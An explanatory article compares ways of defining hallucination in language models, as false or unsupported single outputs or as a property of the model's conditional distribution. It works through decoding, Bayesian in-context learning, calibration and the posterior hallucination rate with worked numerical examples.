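# Hallucination as a Property of a Model's Conditional Distribution or of Single Outputs

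## How a language model produces an answer

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" usually means a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, typically an invented court ruling, book title or date of birth. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), notes on an MIT lecture, defines it more simply as false information that a language model outputs. *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead calls a response a hallucination when it is improbable under the process that generated the examples in the prompt. The paper's goal is to estimate how often a model will give such responses.

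The two usages agree on many ordinary cases, so they are easy to confuse. But a reader with an encyclopedia can apply the lecture-notes definition to a single sentence, while Jesson and colleagues' definition is meaningless without a specified probability distribution. Understanding why requires knowing roughly how a model gets from a prompt to an answer.

### From tokens to whole responses

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, which starts with the user's prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their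 total, so that the probabilities sum to one. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

These step-by-step probabilities fix a probability for every complete response. If c is the prompt and the response r consists of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, then

p(r | c) = p(w₁ | c) × p(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

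A model's conditional distribution for a given prompt is the full set of these numbers, one for every possible response. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, needed this product when they asked models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Some models split "tails" into two tokens, so the probability of "tails" is the probability of its first part times the probability of its second part given the first. Gupta and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to sum to one, because the model also gives some probability to every other continuation.

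The whole distribution is too large to write out, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Researchers instead compute the probability of a few responses that interest them, or they sample responses repeatedly and count the results.

### Decoding

Decoding is the procedure that picks one response from the distribution. The simplest version draws each token at random according to its probability. Most systems also let the operator set a temperature τ, and the program divides every score by τ before applying the softmax. Setting τ = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and in the limit τ → 0 the program always takes the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. A very high temperature makes all tokens almost equally likely. Another common setting limits the draw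 to the k most likely tokens.

Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia, that each candidate answer is one token, and that the model gives Canberra 60 per cent, Sydney 30 and Melbourne 10. (The figures are invented.) Temperature then has the following effect, to the nearest per cent:

| Answer | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 78% | 60% | 47% | 100% |
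| Sydney | 20% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Melbourne | 2% | 10% | 19% | 0% |

The chance of a wrong answer ranges from 0 to 53 per cent across the columns, although the network is the same in each. Greedy decoding does not guarantee a correct answer, because it would have produced the wrong city every time if the model had given Sydney the 60 per cent probability.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most likely complete response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. If ten equally likely continuations follow A, each response that starts with A has probability 0.06. If one continuation of B has probability 0.9, that response has probability 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it chooses A first.

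### One question, three birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate the distribution behind a model's answers. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt requested a day and month, and only if the model knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

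Each of the three answers is false, and anyone who knows the correct date can tell this without comparing them. The disagreement among them is evidence about the model's conditional distribution. If one date had held 90 per cent of the probability, three independent draws would have produced three different dates less than 3 per cent of the time. So the model very probably had no strongly favoured date, but a user who asked once would have seen a specific answer and no sign that the next attempt would differ. Under greedy decoding, the user could have asked three times and received the same wrong date each time.

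Wrong answers can also cluster. The same paper reports ten trials in which DeepSeek-V3 had to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model answered 2 or 3 every time, though the correct answer is 1.

Later models made such errors too. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. All three were wrong: ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The experiment drew only one answer from each model's distribution, so it is weaker evidence than the birthday example of how any one model spreads its probability.

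### Inferring a rule from examples

Jesson and colleagues' definition relies on a few ideas from Bayesian statistics, which can be introduced with bags of poker chips. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) drew inspiration for *BayesBench* from a 1960s psychology experiment in which people watched someone draw chips from one of two bags and judged which bag it was. Suppose 70 per cent of the chips in bag A are red and 30 per cent of those in bag B, the rest are blue, and each chip is put back after it is drawn. The bag is the mechanism, the unobserved thing that generates the data. Before any draw the two bags are equally likely, and these starting probabilities are the prior.

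Now we draw two red chips. Bag A produces two reds with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and bag B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since both bags were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The updated probabilities, 0.84 for A and 0.16 for B, are the posterior.

To forecast the next chip, one averages the two bags' proportions of red chips, weighted by the posterior: 0.84 × 0.7 + 0.16 × 0.3, or about 0.64 for red. This forecast is called the posterior predictive. Because it is an average, it can differ from every mechanism that might be producing the chips, as it does here, where neither bag contains 64 per cent red chips.

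A coin of unknown bias works the same way, except that the mechanism is the bias, which can be any number between 0 and 1. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the posterior predictive probability of heads after n flips with h heads is (1 + h)/(2 + n). This probability is 0.5 before any flip, 0.8 after three heads in a row, and about 0.70 after 70 heads in 100 flips.

Jesson and colleagues apply this to prompts that contain worked examples. In one of their illustrations, the prompt lists news snippets, each labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, and ends with an unlabelled snippet about British canoeists. The mechanism, written f, is whatever rule or process generated the pairs of snippets and labels. Many mechanisms are possible before the examples are seen, and the examples make some of them more probable than others. For the last snippet x, the ideal prediction of its label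 y is the posterior predictive, which is the average of p(y | x, f) over mechanisms, weighted by how probable each f is given the examples.

Jesson and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming a real model's conditional distribution matches this ideal prediction. The evidence for that assumption is mixed even for coin flips. Gupta and colleagues found that every model they tested was initially biased towards heads. Models without instruction training mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent, whatever bias the prompt stated. Showing the models actual flips worked better. As few as three improved the predictions markedly, though even a hundred did not remove the error. When the coin's bias changed halfway through a sequence, the predictions roughly followed Bayes' rule with older flips discounted. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the departures from the ideal come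 mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updating.

Samanta and colleagues found less support for the Bayesian picture. They fed flips one at a time to seven open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and compared the predictions with the formula above. Predictions generally moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to one half and the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1, which looks like a problem with the updating itself. Part of the mismatch with the formula comes from the prompt format, since the models, especially the smaller ones, behaved differently when given the whole sequence in one prompt. Both studies used open models well below the current frontier in capability, and at least for those models, the Bayesian picture is a rough approximation whose accuracy varies with the task.

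### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A language model's forecasts may be the probabilities it states in words or those implied by its conditional distribution. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. The implied probabilities closely matched the frequency of correct answers after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning.

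A perfectly calibrated model can still give mostly wrong answers. A model with no information about anyone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. Over many people, each date is right about one time in 365, which matches the probability the model gave it, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But when it names a date, it is wrong about 364 times in 365. A single wrong date is therefore almost no evidence about the model's calibration, which can only be measured over many questions.

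The spread in a model's answers can come from two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which bag is on the table. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variety that would remain even with full knowledge of the mechanism. For example, someone who knows that the bag is A still cannot say what colour the next chip will be. Jesson and colleagues measure the aleatoric part as the average entropy (a standard measure of unpredictability, in bits) of the answer once the mechanism is known. They measure the epistemic part as the mutual information between mechanism and answer, which is how much learning the mechanism would reduce that unpredictability. In the chip example, the aleatoric part stays at 0.88 bits because the two bags are equally mixed. The epistemic part is 0.12 bits before any draw and 0.06 after two reds, and it shrinks towards zero as further draws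 reveal the bag.

A birthday question has one right answer, so a model that spreads its probability over many dates is missing knowledge. A request for a kitten's name has thousands of good answers, so even a well-informed model should spread its probability widely. Ambiguous prompts are harder to classify. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They connect such cases with aleatoric uncertainty and leave them outside their definition of error, which depends only on the prompt and the response.

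### A label, a rate, and a label that depends on a distribution

People often conflate three things when they discuss hallucination. One is a label on a single response. For example, "15 June" is a false answer to the birthday question whether the model gave it a probability of 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

Another is the rate at which a distribution yields responses with that label. For one prompt, the rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the false responses. It is a property of the distribution rather than of any single answer, and it depends on decoding. In the Australian example, "Sydney" is false at every temperature, but the rate of false answers changes with temperature. Krishnamurthy makes the same point about temperature and separates the label from the rate in the formulas. The label is an indicator for whether the claims in one response fail a fact check, and the rate is the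 expectation of that indicator over prompts and responses. The accompanying prose separates the two less clearly, because it also requires the model to have given the false claim a high probability. A false claim that was sampled despite having a low probability is therefore a hallucination by the formula but not by the prose.

The remaining possibility is to label a single response but use a distribution to define the label. Jesson and colleagues take the responses that together have high probability under the mechanism, for example 95 per cent, and call anything outside that set a hallucination. Suppose a bag holds 99 red chips and one blue, and a model must produce a plausible next draw. The answer "blue" falls outside the 95 per cent set, so it counts as a hallucination, even though it is not false and the bag does contain a blue chip. Similarly, in the news example, the model sometimes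 labelled the story about the canoeists "Olympics", which may be a fair description but is not among the labels that the prompt uses.

This label also has a rate, and the posterior hallucination rate that Jesson and colleagues estimate is a version of it. "Hallucination is a property of the distribution" can therefore mean either that the quantity of interest is a rate or that the label itself refers to probabilities. Kalai and colleagues prove theorems about rates, but when they apply them to hallucination, the label depends only on whether the output is false.

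The dispute is over whether "hallucination" should name a property of a model's conditional distribution or of a single output. It is partly verbal, but it matters to anyone who has to test or rely on a model. A lawyer who has filed a brief with an invented precedent needs a word for that one response, however low the model's average rate of false answers. A company that lowers its chatbot's temperature may truthfully report fewer false answers even though the underlying model hasn't changed. Whether hallucination is avoidable also depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is avoidable because a model can abstain. Abstaining prevents false answers, but it could itself be an improbable response to a prompt whose examples all give definite answers.

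The definitions also require different evidence. To check whether an answer is false, a tester needs the answer and a reliable source. To estimate a rate, the tester needs a record of the decoding settings and either many answers or access to the model's probabilities. To apply the label that Jesson and colleagues propose, the tester also needs a way to work out which responses the mechanism makes likely, and nobody observes the mechanism outside toy problems.

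## Hallucination as a false or unsupported output

An output-level definition identifies hallucinations by comparing a response with something outside the model. Researchers first compared responses with the text the model had to translate or summarize, and later with facts about the world. The two comparisons can give different results because the source text may leave out a true fact or contain a false one.

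### Support from a source

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" approvingly, for techniques that fill in missing image detail. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace its use for language back to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied a stricter test to summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the source document did not support, but they allowed paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document.

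Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it confirms that he had held the office. Maynez and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, because the model misrepresented material from the document. Another system dated the election to 2016, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never mentions that year. The date is correct, and the journalist's own summary included it. Maynez and colleagues call such correct additions factual hallucinations.

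*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines the two types by their logical relation to the source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article dates the US approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines never mentions China, a summary that says China has started clinical trials contains an extrinsic one. These definitions don't quite match those of Maynez and colleagues. Their objection to the intrinsic example is only that the article doesn't confirm that Khan was once mayor. If the article doesn't contradict this either, the example is extrinsic by Ji and colleagues' definition.

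Maynez and colleagues also measured how often hallucinations occurred. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four from different systems and one by the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. Between 73 and 79 per cent of each system's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked, as did 77 per cent of the journalists' summaries.

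As far as anyone knows, the journalists had not invented anything. Their summaries were the opening sentences of the articles, which often contain facts that the rest of the text doesn't repeat. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 7 per cent of their summaries, against 17 to 20 per cent of the systems' summaries. But the overall hallucination rate could not distinguish facts a reporter knew from outside the article from claims a model made up.

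Checking the facts distinguished unsupported outputs from false ones more clearly. Annotators looked up the systems' unsupported summaries in sources such as Wikipedia and found that over 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. They did not check the journalists' sentences, which Maynez and colleagues presumed were factual. For the best system, accepting true additions raised the share of acceptable summaries from 27 to 35 per cent. The systems and their error rates are long obsolete, but the distinction between "unsupported" and "false" still applies.

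### Falsehood and confidence

A person who asks a chatbot for a birthday usually supplies no source document. Ji and colleagues had already found that the "source" varied by task: the text in summarization, a table or other data in data-to-text generation, and the conversation or some supplied background in dialogue. In question answering it was world knowledge, so "unfaithful to the source" means much the same as "false". Where the source is narrower, this definition can give odd results. For example, Ji and colleagues count a real person's phone number reproduced from a model's training data as a hallucination, because the number is not in the source.

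Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into three categories in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. An input-conflicting response departs from what the user supplied, as when a summary calls the user's friend Hill "Lucas". A context-conflicting response contradicts the model's own earlier text. A fact-conflicting response contradicts established knowledge, for example by naming the wrong mother for King Afonso II of Portugal. They observe that recent research concentrates on fact-conflicting cases.

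They also count everything unverifiable as fact-conflicting, to have a clear standard. They admit that this is awkward for a proposed research idea, which nobody can verify in advance but which may be useful. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, for example when a model asked about the capital of France answers "The capital of a European country".

Some definitions also require the false response to be confident. Kalai and colleagues open their 2026 paper with "confident, plausible falsehoods", and Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write of incorrect "facts" stated with high confidence. But Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, found this requirement in only 35 per cent of the hallucination papers they audited.

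Kim and colleagues count a response as confident unless it openly expresses doubt, so the term describes the wording rather than the model's probabilities. DeepSeek-V3's "15 June" was confident in this sense, even though the model very probably had no strongly favoured date. The confidence requirement therefore still concerns a single output, and a tester can apply it without knowing any probabilities.

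The versions give different verdicts on quite ordinary responses:

| Response | Unsupported by the source | False about the world | Confident falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2016", added to the summary of the mayoral article | Yes | No | No |
| "2021", for an Ebola vaccine approval that the article dates to 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A summary that faithfully repeats an article's mistake | No | Yes | Yes |
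| "Perhaps 15 June, but I'm not sure", for Kalai's birthday | No source to check | Yes | No |

### Van Deemter's critique

The definitions can conflict even when everyone agrees on the source. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) shows this using a program that turns database entries into sentences. The example entry describes x as a restaurant with Italian food and low prices. Van Deemter compares Ji and colleagues' two types with a scheme by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, in which an output is a hallucination if it does not follow from the entry, and an omission if the entry does not follow from it.

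| Output | Hallucination/omission scheme | Intrinsic/extrinsic scheme | Van Deemter's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No label | Too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | Both | Extrinsic | Independent |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Both | Intrinsic | Contradictory |

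The hallucination/omission scheme assigns the same label to the veggie restaurant and the Norwegian one, although only "Norwegian" contradicts the entry. The intrinsic/extrinsic scheme puts a sentence that only adds "veggie" in the same category as one that also drops the cuisine and the price. Van Deemter's own categories avoid both problems because they depend on whether the output follows from the entry, whether the entry follows from the output and, if neither does, whether the two are incompatible.

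Van Deemter acknowledges that these categories leave some problems unsolved, including how to treat partly true texts. "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" gets the price right and "a Norwegian restaurant" omits it, yet both are classed simply as contradictory. Logical consequence shows whether a text adds or loses information, but not how much.

Whether data support a vague claim is harder to judge. For example, a temperature above 22 °C may or may not support "it's a warm day". In a pilot study of commercial advertisements, van Deemter and colleagues encouraged annotators to overlook phrases such as "amazing atmosphere", since nobody could easily prove them false in court. That instruction is sensible, but it has annotators judge whether anyone could show a claim to be false instead of whether the data support it.

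A text can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. If a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, listeners will conclude that none is coming. Van Deemter also borrows an example of a half-truth, in which a man boasts of his permanent job at a company but leaves out that the company is nearly bankrupt. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to consider what a reader will infer as well as what the text states. Van Deemter suggests using a logic of beliefs and intentions for this, but expects annotators who try to apply it to essays to disagree substantially.

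Answers to open-ended questions and essays have no obvious source to check them against. If everything that shaped the response counts as the source, including the training data, then the source contradicts itself. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so every response would count as supported. Van Deemter notes that avoiding this would require a non-classical logic. The alternative is to ask whether the response is true, which works for questions about capital cities but much less well for political essays.

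### A definition with the reference spelled out

Liu and colleagues try to settle what counts as the source by requiring evaluators to declare it. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge might call it correct.

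On this account, an evaluator must specify a reference world, a view and a conflict policy. The reference world is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world. The view is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy determines which source takes precedence when two conflict. For a prompt c and a single claim a, these choices fix a value T(c, a), which is true, false or unknown. A response is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim a for which T(c, a) is false.

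Liu and colleagues' test case for summaries is an article about an invented company, TechCorp. Its quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and its chief executive blamed supply chains. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but states that the company exceeded expectations and that the chief executive praised its strong performance. The article is the reference world, and nothing overrides it. They mark the revenue claim true and the other two false, so the summary is a hallucination.

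The claim about expectations plainly contradicts the article. The claim about praise is less clear, since a chief executive can blame suppliers for a shortfall and still praise the company. Liu and colleagues can call it false because they stipulate that the article describes events completely. But if anything a complete article leaves out is false, then "2016" would be false in the mayoral summary, although the election did take place that year. Without the stipulation, unsupported additions are unknown rather than false, and the unified definition does not count a response as a hallucination if its only fault is an unknown claim. Most of the hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found were such additions. The unified definition therefore covers the older usage only if the evaluator treats claims missing from the source as false.

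It doesn't cover omissions either. A summary that gave TechCorp's revenue and left out the missed forecast would contain no false claim.

A model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The remark about the novels is true, but Jon Fosse won the prize, and one false claim is enough to make the response a hallucination. The view is empty because the model answers from memory, but the Nobel records are part of the reference world, so the error still counts. If the prompt had contained a short story in which Murakami wins, and the conflict policy put the prompt first, the same answer would be true. The definition doesn't determine which policy to choose, but evaluators can use it to recognize when they disagree about the policy rather than about the response.

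The formula also does not match its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for mistaken beliefs about the reference world, and they list separately the case of a model that may know it is uncertain but has learnt to sound confident. The formula cannot separate the two cases because it depends only on the claims in the response. It counts a wrong birthday as a hallucination whether the model was mistaken or bluffing, and determining which would require evidence beyond that single response.

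### From a label to a rate

Once evaluators can label responses, they can define an error rate. For each prompt c, Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible responses into a valid set V(c) and an error set E(c). Let μ(c) be the probability that a user sends prompt c, and p(r | c) the model's probability of response r. The error rate is

err = Σ_c μ(c) × Σ_{r ∈ E(c)} p(r | c).

The inner sum is the total probability that the model gives to erroneous responses to one prompt, and the outer sum averages this over prompts. In the invented Australian example, E(c) contains Sydney and Melbourne, which have a combined probability of 40 per cent at temperature 1. Suppose the model also gives wrong answers 1 per cent of the time when asked for the capital of France. If users ask about France three times as often as about Australia, the error rate is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 11 per cent.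 If they ask both questions equally often, it is about 21 per cent, even though the model and the labels are the same. The rate is therefore a property of the model's conditional distributions, weighted by how often each prompt occurs, although each answer is still judged true or false individually.

Some formulas for a hallucination rate use only one output per prompt instead of the whole distribution. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines "hallucination risk" by scoring the model's one output for each prompt 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if not, then averaging over prompts. This is natural if the model always gives the same output for a given prompt. Under greedy decoding, the Australian prompt would score 0 because Canberra is the most likely answer, even though 40 per cent of the model's probability is on wrong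 cities. If decoding is random, the score is random too, and one has to average it over draws to recover the formula above.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination is hard to define, partly because a response can contain several vague claims, so they reason about an arbitrary set of errors without specifying what belongs in it. They compare this with the theory of classification, where one can prove results about telling dogs from cats without deciding how to label a picture that contains both. They assume only that every plausible response to a given prompt is either valid or an error. The same response can be valid for one prompt and an error for another. After "She lost it and was completely out of", they treat "her mind" as valid and "his mind" as an error, and they reverse these labels when the prompt begins "He lost it".

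Because of this generality, their lower bounds on the error rate apply to more than one definition of hallucination. The error set can consist of plausible falsehoods, or of statements not grounded in the training data, as long as the training data contain no errors. But an evaluator cannot use the theorems to decide whether "an amazing atmosphere" belongs in the set.

Counting errors per response rather than per claim can also change the rate a great deal. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they concede that degrees of error would be more natural for something like a biography. Suppose each claim in a 50-claim biography has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false. The chance of at least one falsehood is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A model could lower its per-response error rate by writing shorter biographies,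 even if its individual claims were no more accurate.

### Checking responses in practice

The best argument for defining hallucination at the level of single outputs is that single outputs cause the harm. If a summary of a patient's records lists the wrong medicine, the patient is in danger even if the model was very unlikely to produce that summary. Anyone with the records can also check whether the summary is a hallucination, without access to the model.

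However, the check depends on the quality of the reference. Zhang and colleagues note that general questions have no single authoritative source, and that choosing a suitable one for each prompt is difficult. A common approach is to retrieve evidence from a large database and have another language model compare it with the response. Yang and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee such databases or inspect them by hand, and that the checking model may also hallucinate.

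Even a fairly accurate checker can distort a low rate of false responses. Suppose 5 per cent of responses are false and the checker mislabels 5 per cent of true responses and 5 per cent of false ones. The measured rate is then 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent, and half of the responses the checker flags are true.

Evaluators can avoid much of this by building the reference world themselves. Liu and colleagues propose using chess positions, where a program can check a claim such as "White can capture Black's queen in one move" against the board. This produces reliable labels with little effort, though a model's accuracy about chess may not predict its accuracy about medicine well.

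Even with a perfect reference, an evaluator learns little about the model from a single draw. One false answer shows that the model assigns some probability to the error set for that prompt, but the total could be 1 per cent or 100 per cent. A correct answer is no more conclusive. At temperature 1, the model in the Australian example answers "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time, so it would give five correct answers in a row about 8 per cent of the time.

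## Hallucination as a response unlikely under what the context implies

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) separates two roles of context, as evidence for judging a response and as a rule for producing one. An evaluator can check a summary against the document the user provided. If the user instead types four news snippets with their topics, and then a fifth without one, the first four demonstrate the rule for responding to the fifth. Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a rule from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters.

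Jesson and colleagues built their definition for in-context learning. It is a posterior definition because whether a response is a hallucination depends on the mechanism that the context implies. In the news example, they drew 24 labels for the story about the canoeists from Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. Six were labels other than "Sports", including "Athletics" and "Entertainment", and Jesson and colleagues describe this as a hallucination rate of 25 per cent.

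### Likely sets

Suppose first that the evaluator knows the mechanism f. For a question x, the mechanism gives each possible response y a probability p(y | x, f). A likely set S(f, x) is any set of responses for which

P(Y ∈ S(f, x) | x, f) ≥ 1 − ε,

where Y is a response that the mechanism produces and ε is a number that the evaluator chooses, such as 0.05. A response is a hallucination with respect to f and x if it lies outside S(f, x).

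Jesson and colleagues illustrate this with a mechanism that places y on a known straight line and adds normally distributed noise. The interval around the line between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the noise contains 95 per cent of the mechanism's responses. It can therefore serve as the likely set for ε = 0.05, and any y outside it is a hallucination.

The inequality alone allows too many sets, including the set of all possible responses, under which nothing would be a hallucination. Jesson and colleagues therefore add a rule based on log p(y | x, f), the logarithm of a response's probability under the mechanism. They define Q as the smallest number q for which the mechanism has at least probability ε of producing a response with a log probability of q or less. The likely set contains every response whose log probability is Q or higher. This rule discards the least probable responses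 first and stops before their total probability reaches ε.

Jesson and colleagues note that the mechanism can simply be a list of the probabilities of every possible question-answer pair, so no one needs to be able to state it as a rule. Its existence is therefore a weak assumption, provided the examples are independent draws from the same task. The definition also doesn't require the mechanism to be truthful.

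Another of their illustrations is a prompt whose examples give the values of integrals as fractions. The last question asks for the integral of x² from −3 to 3, which is 18. If the mechanism always writes reduced fractions, "18/1" is likely and "54/3" is a hallucination, although the two are equal. But the examples may also fit a mechanism that doesn't reduce its fractions, in which case the context doesn't determine whether "54/3" is a hallucination. Another example with the answer "60/1" would largely settle the question.

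### The true rate and the posterior rate

Let D be the examples in the prompt and f* the mechanism that really generated them. The model doesn't know f*, so it answers from its own conditional distribution p(y | x, D). The true hallucination rate is the probability that such an answer falls outside the likely set of the real mechanism:

h*(f*, x) = Σ_{y ∉ S(f*, x)} p(y | x, D).

For continuous responses, an integral replaces the sum. The rate is high when the model puts a lot of probability on responses that the mechanism would rarely produce. We expect this when the prompt contains few examples.

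Outside toy problems the evaluator doesn't know f* either, but the examples are evidence about it. The posterior hallucination rate (PHR) averages the true rate over all the mechanisms that might be the real one, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

PHR(x) = Σ_f p(f | D) × Σ_{y ∉ S(f, x)} p(y | x, D).

Suppose the examples leave two mechanisms possible and the only answers are A and B. With ε = 0.05, the quantities are as follows.

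| | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of answer A | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability of answer B | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Likely set | A only | B only |
| True hallucination rate if this is the real mechanism | 0.308 | 0.692 |

The last row comes from the posterior predictive. It gives A a probability of 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.692, which leaves 0.308 for B. If mechanism 1 is real, the model hallucinates whenever it answers B, and if mechanism 2 is real, it hallucinates whenever it answers A. The PHR is therefore

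0.7 × 0.308 + 0.3 × 0.692 = 0.423.

A model that always answered A would hallucinate only if mechanism 2 were real, which has a probability of 0.3. Sampling produces hallucinations more often because it is like picking a mechanism at random from the posterior and answering as that mechanism would. The mechanism picked differs from the real one with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the answer is then nearly always a hallucination. The PHR assumes that the model samples, so it overstates the risk for a user whose software always takes the most probable answer.

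Adding examples reduces the PHR far more than changing the decoding does. If both mechanisms treat every question the same way, one more example with the answer A raises the posterior probability of mechanism 1 to 0.99 and lowers the PHR to about 0.04.

### Which probability has to be low

"Low probability" here means low probability under the mechanism, which is easily confused with low token probability. Suppose a mechanism names kittens by choosing uniformly from 1,000 names. Each name has a probability of 0.001, and a long name may also contain several improbable tokens. But no name is less probable than any other, so the threshold Q excludes none of them, and none is a hallucination at any ε.

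A response can have a high probability under the posterior predictive and still be a hallucination. In the two-mechanism example, A is the model's most probable answer, at 0.692, but it is a hallucination if mechanism 2 is real. Conversely, suppose a third mechanism with a posterior probability of 0.01 almost always gave the answer C. The model would answer C only about 1 per cent of the time, but if that mechanism were real, C would be the only answer that was not a hallucination.

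The answer probabilities alone therefore don't determine the PHR. A different prompt could leave no doubt about the mechanism, and that mechanism could itself answer A with probability 0.692 and B with probability 0.308. The model's distribution over answers would be the same as in the two-mechanism example, but both answers would now belong to the likely set at ε = 0.05, so the PHR would be 0 instead of 0.423. The uncertainty in this prompt is all aleatoric, while in the two-mechanism example it is mostly epistemic. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing how the probability arises from different mechanisms.

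### The choice of ε

The value of ε determines how much aleatoric variety the evaluator tolerates. For example, a bag contains chips that are 60 per cent red, 30 per cent blue and 10 per cent green. A model with this information names a plausible next draw by sampling a colour with exactly these probabilities.

| ε | Likely set | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Red, blue and green | 0 |
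| 0.25 | Red and blue | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | Red | 0.4 |

The model is the same in each row and has nothing left to learn about the bag. Yet at ε = 0.75 it hallucinates 40 per cent of the time, whenever it names blue or green. The rule based on log probability also matters more at this value of ε. Without it, an evaluator could have chosen the set that contains only blue, whose probability of 0.3 satisfies the inequality, and called red the hallucination.

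A small ε suits tasks with many acceptable responses, such as naming kittens, while a large ε suits tasks with a single correct label, because the likely set then contains little besides the mechanism's most probable answer. Jesson and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for regression and to 0.75 when they compare the PHR with the rate of wrong labels. A reported PHR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ε was used.

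### Estimating the rate from imagined examples

A language model provides p(y | x, D), or something close to it, but no list of mechanisms and no posterior over them. Jesson and colleagues get around this by having the model write further examples, which they call imagined. For a prompt with n real examples, the procedure is:

1. The model generates a new question with an answer, and the program adds both to the prompt. This continues until the prompt contains N examples.
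2. The model answers the user's question K times from this extended prompt. The program records the log probability of each answer and takes the ε-quantile of these K numbers as the threshold.
3. The model answers the user's question another K times, this time from the original prompt. The program calculates how probable each answer would be under the extended prompt and counts it as a hallucination if its log probability is below the threshold.
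4. The program repeats all of this M times with fresh imagined examples and averages the shares of hallucinations.

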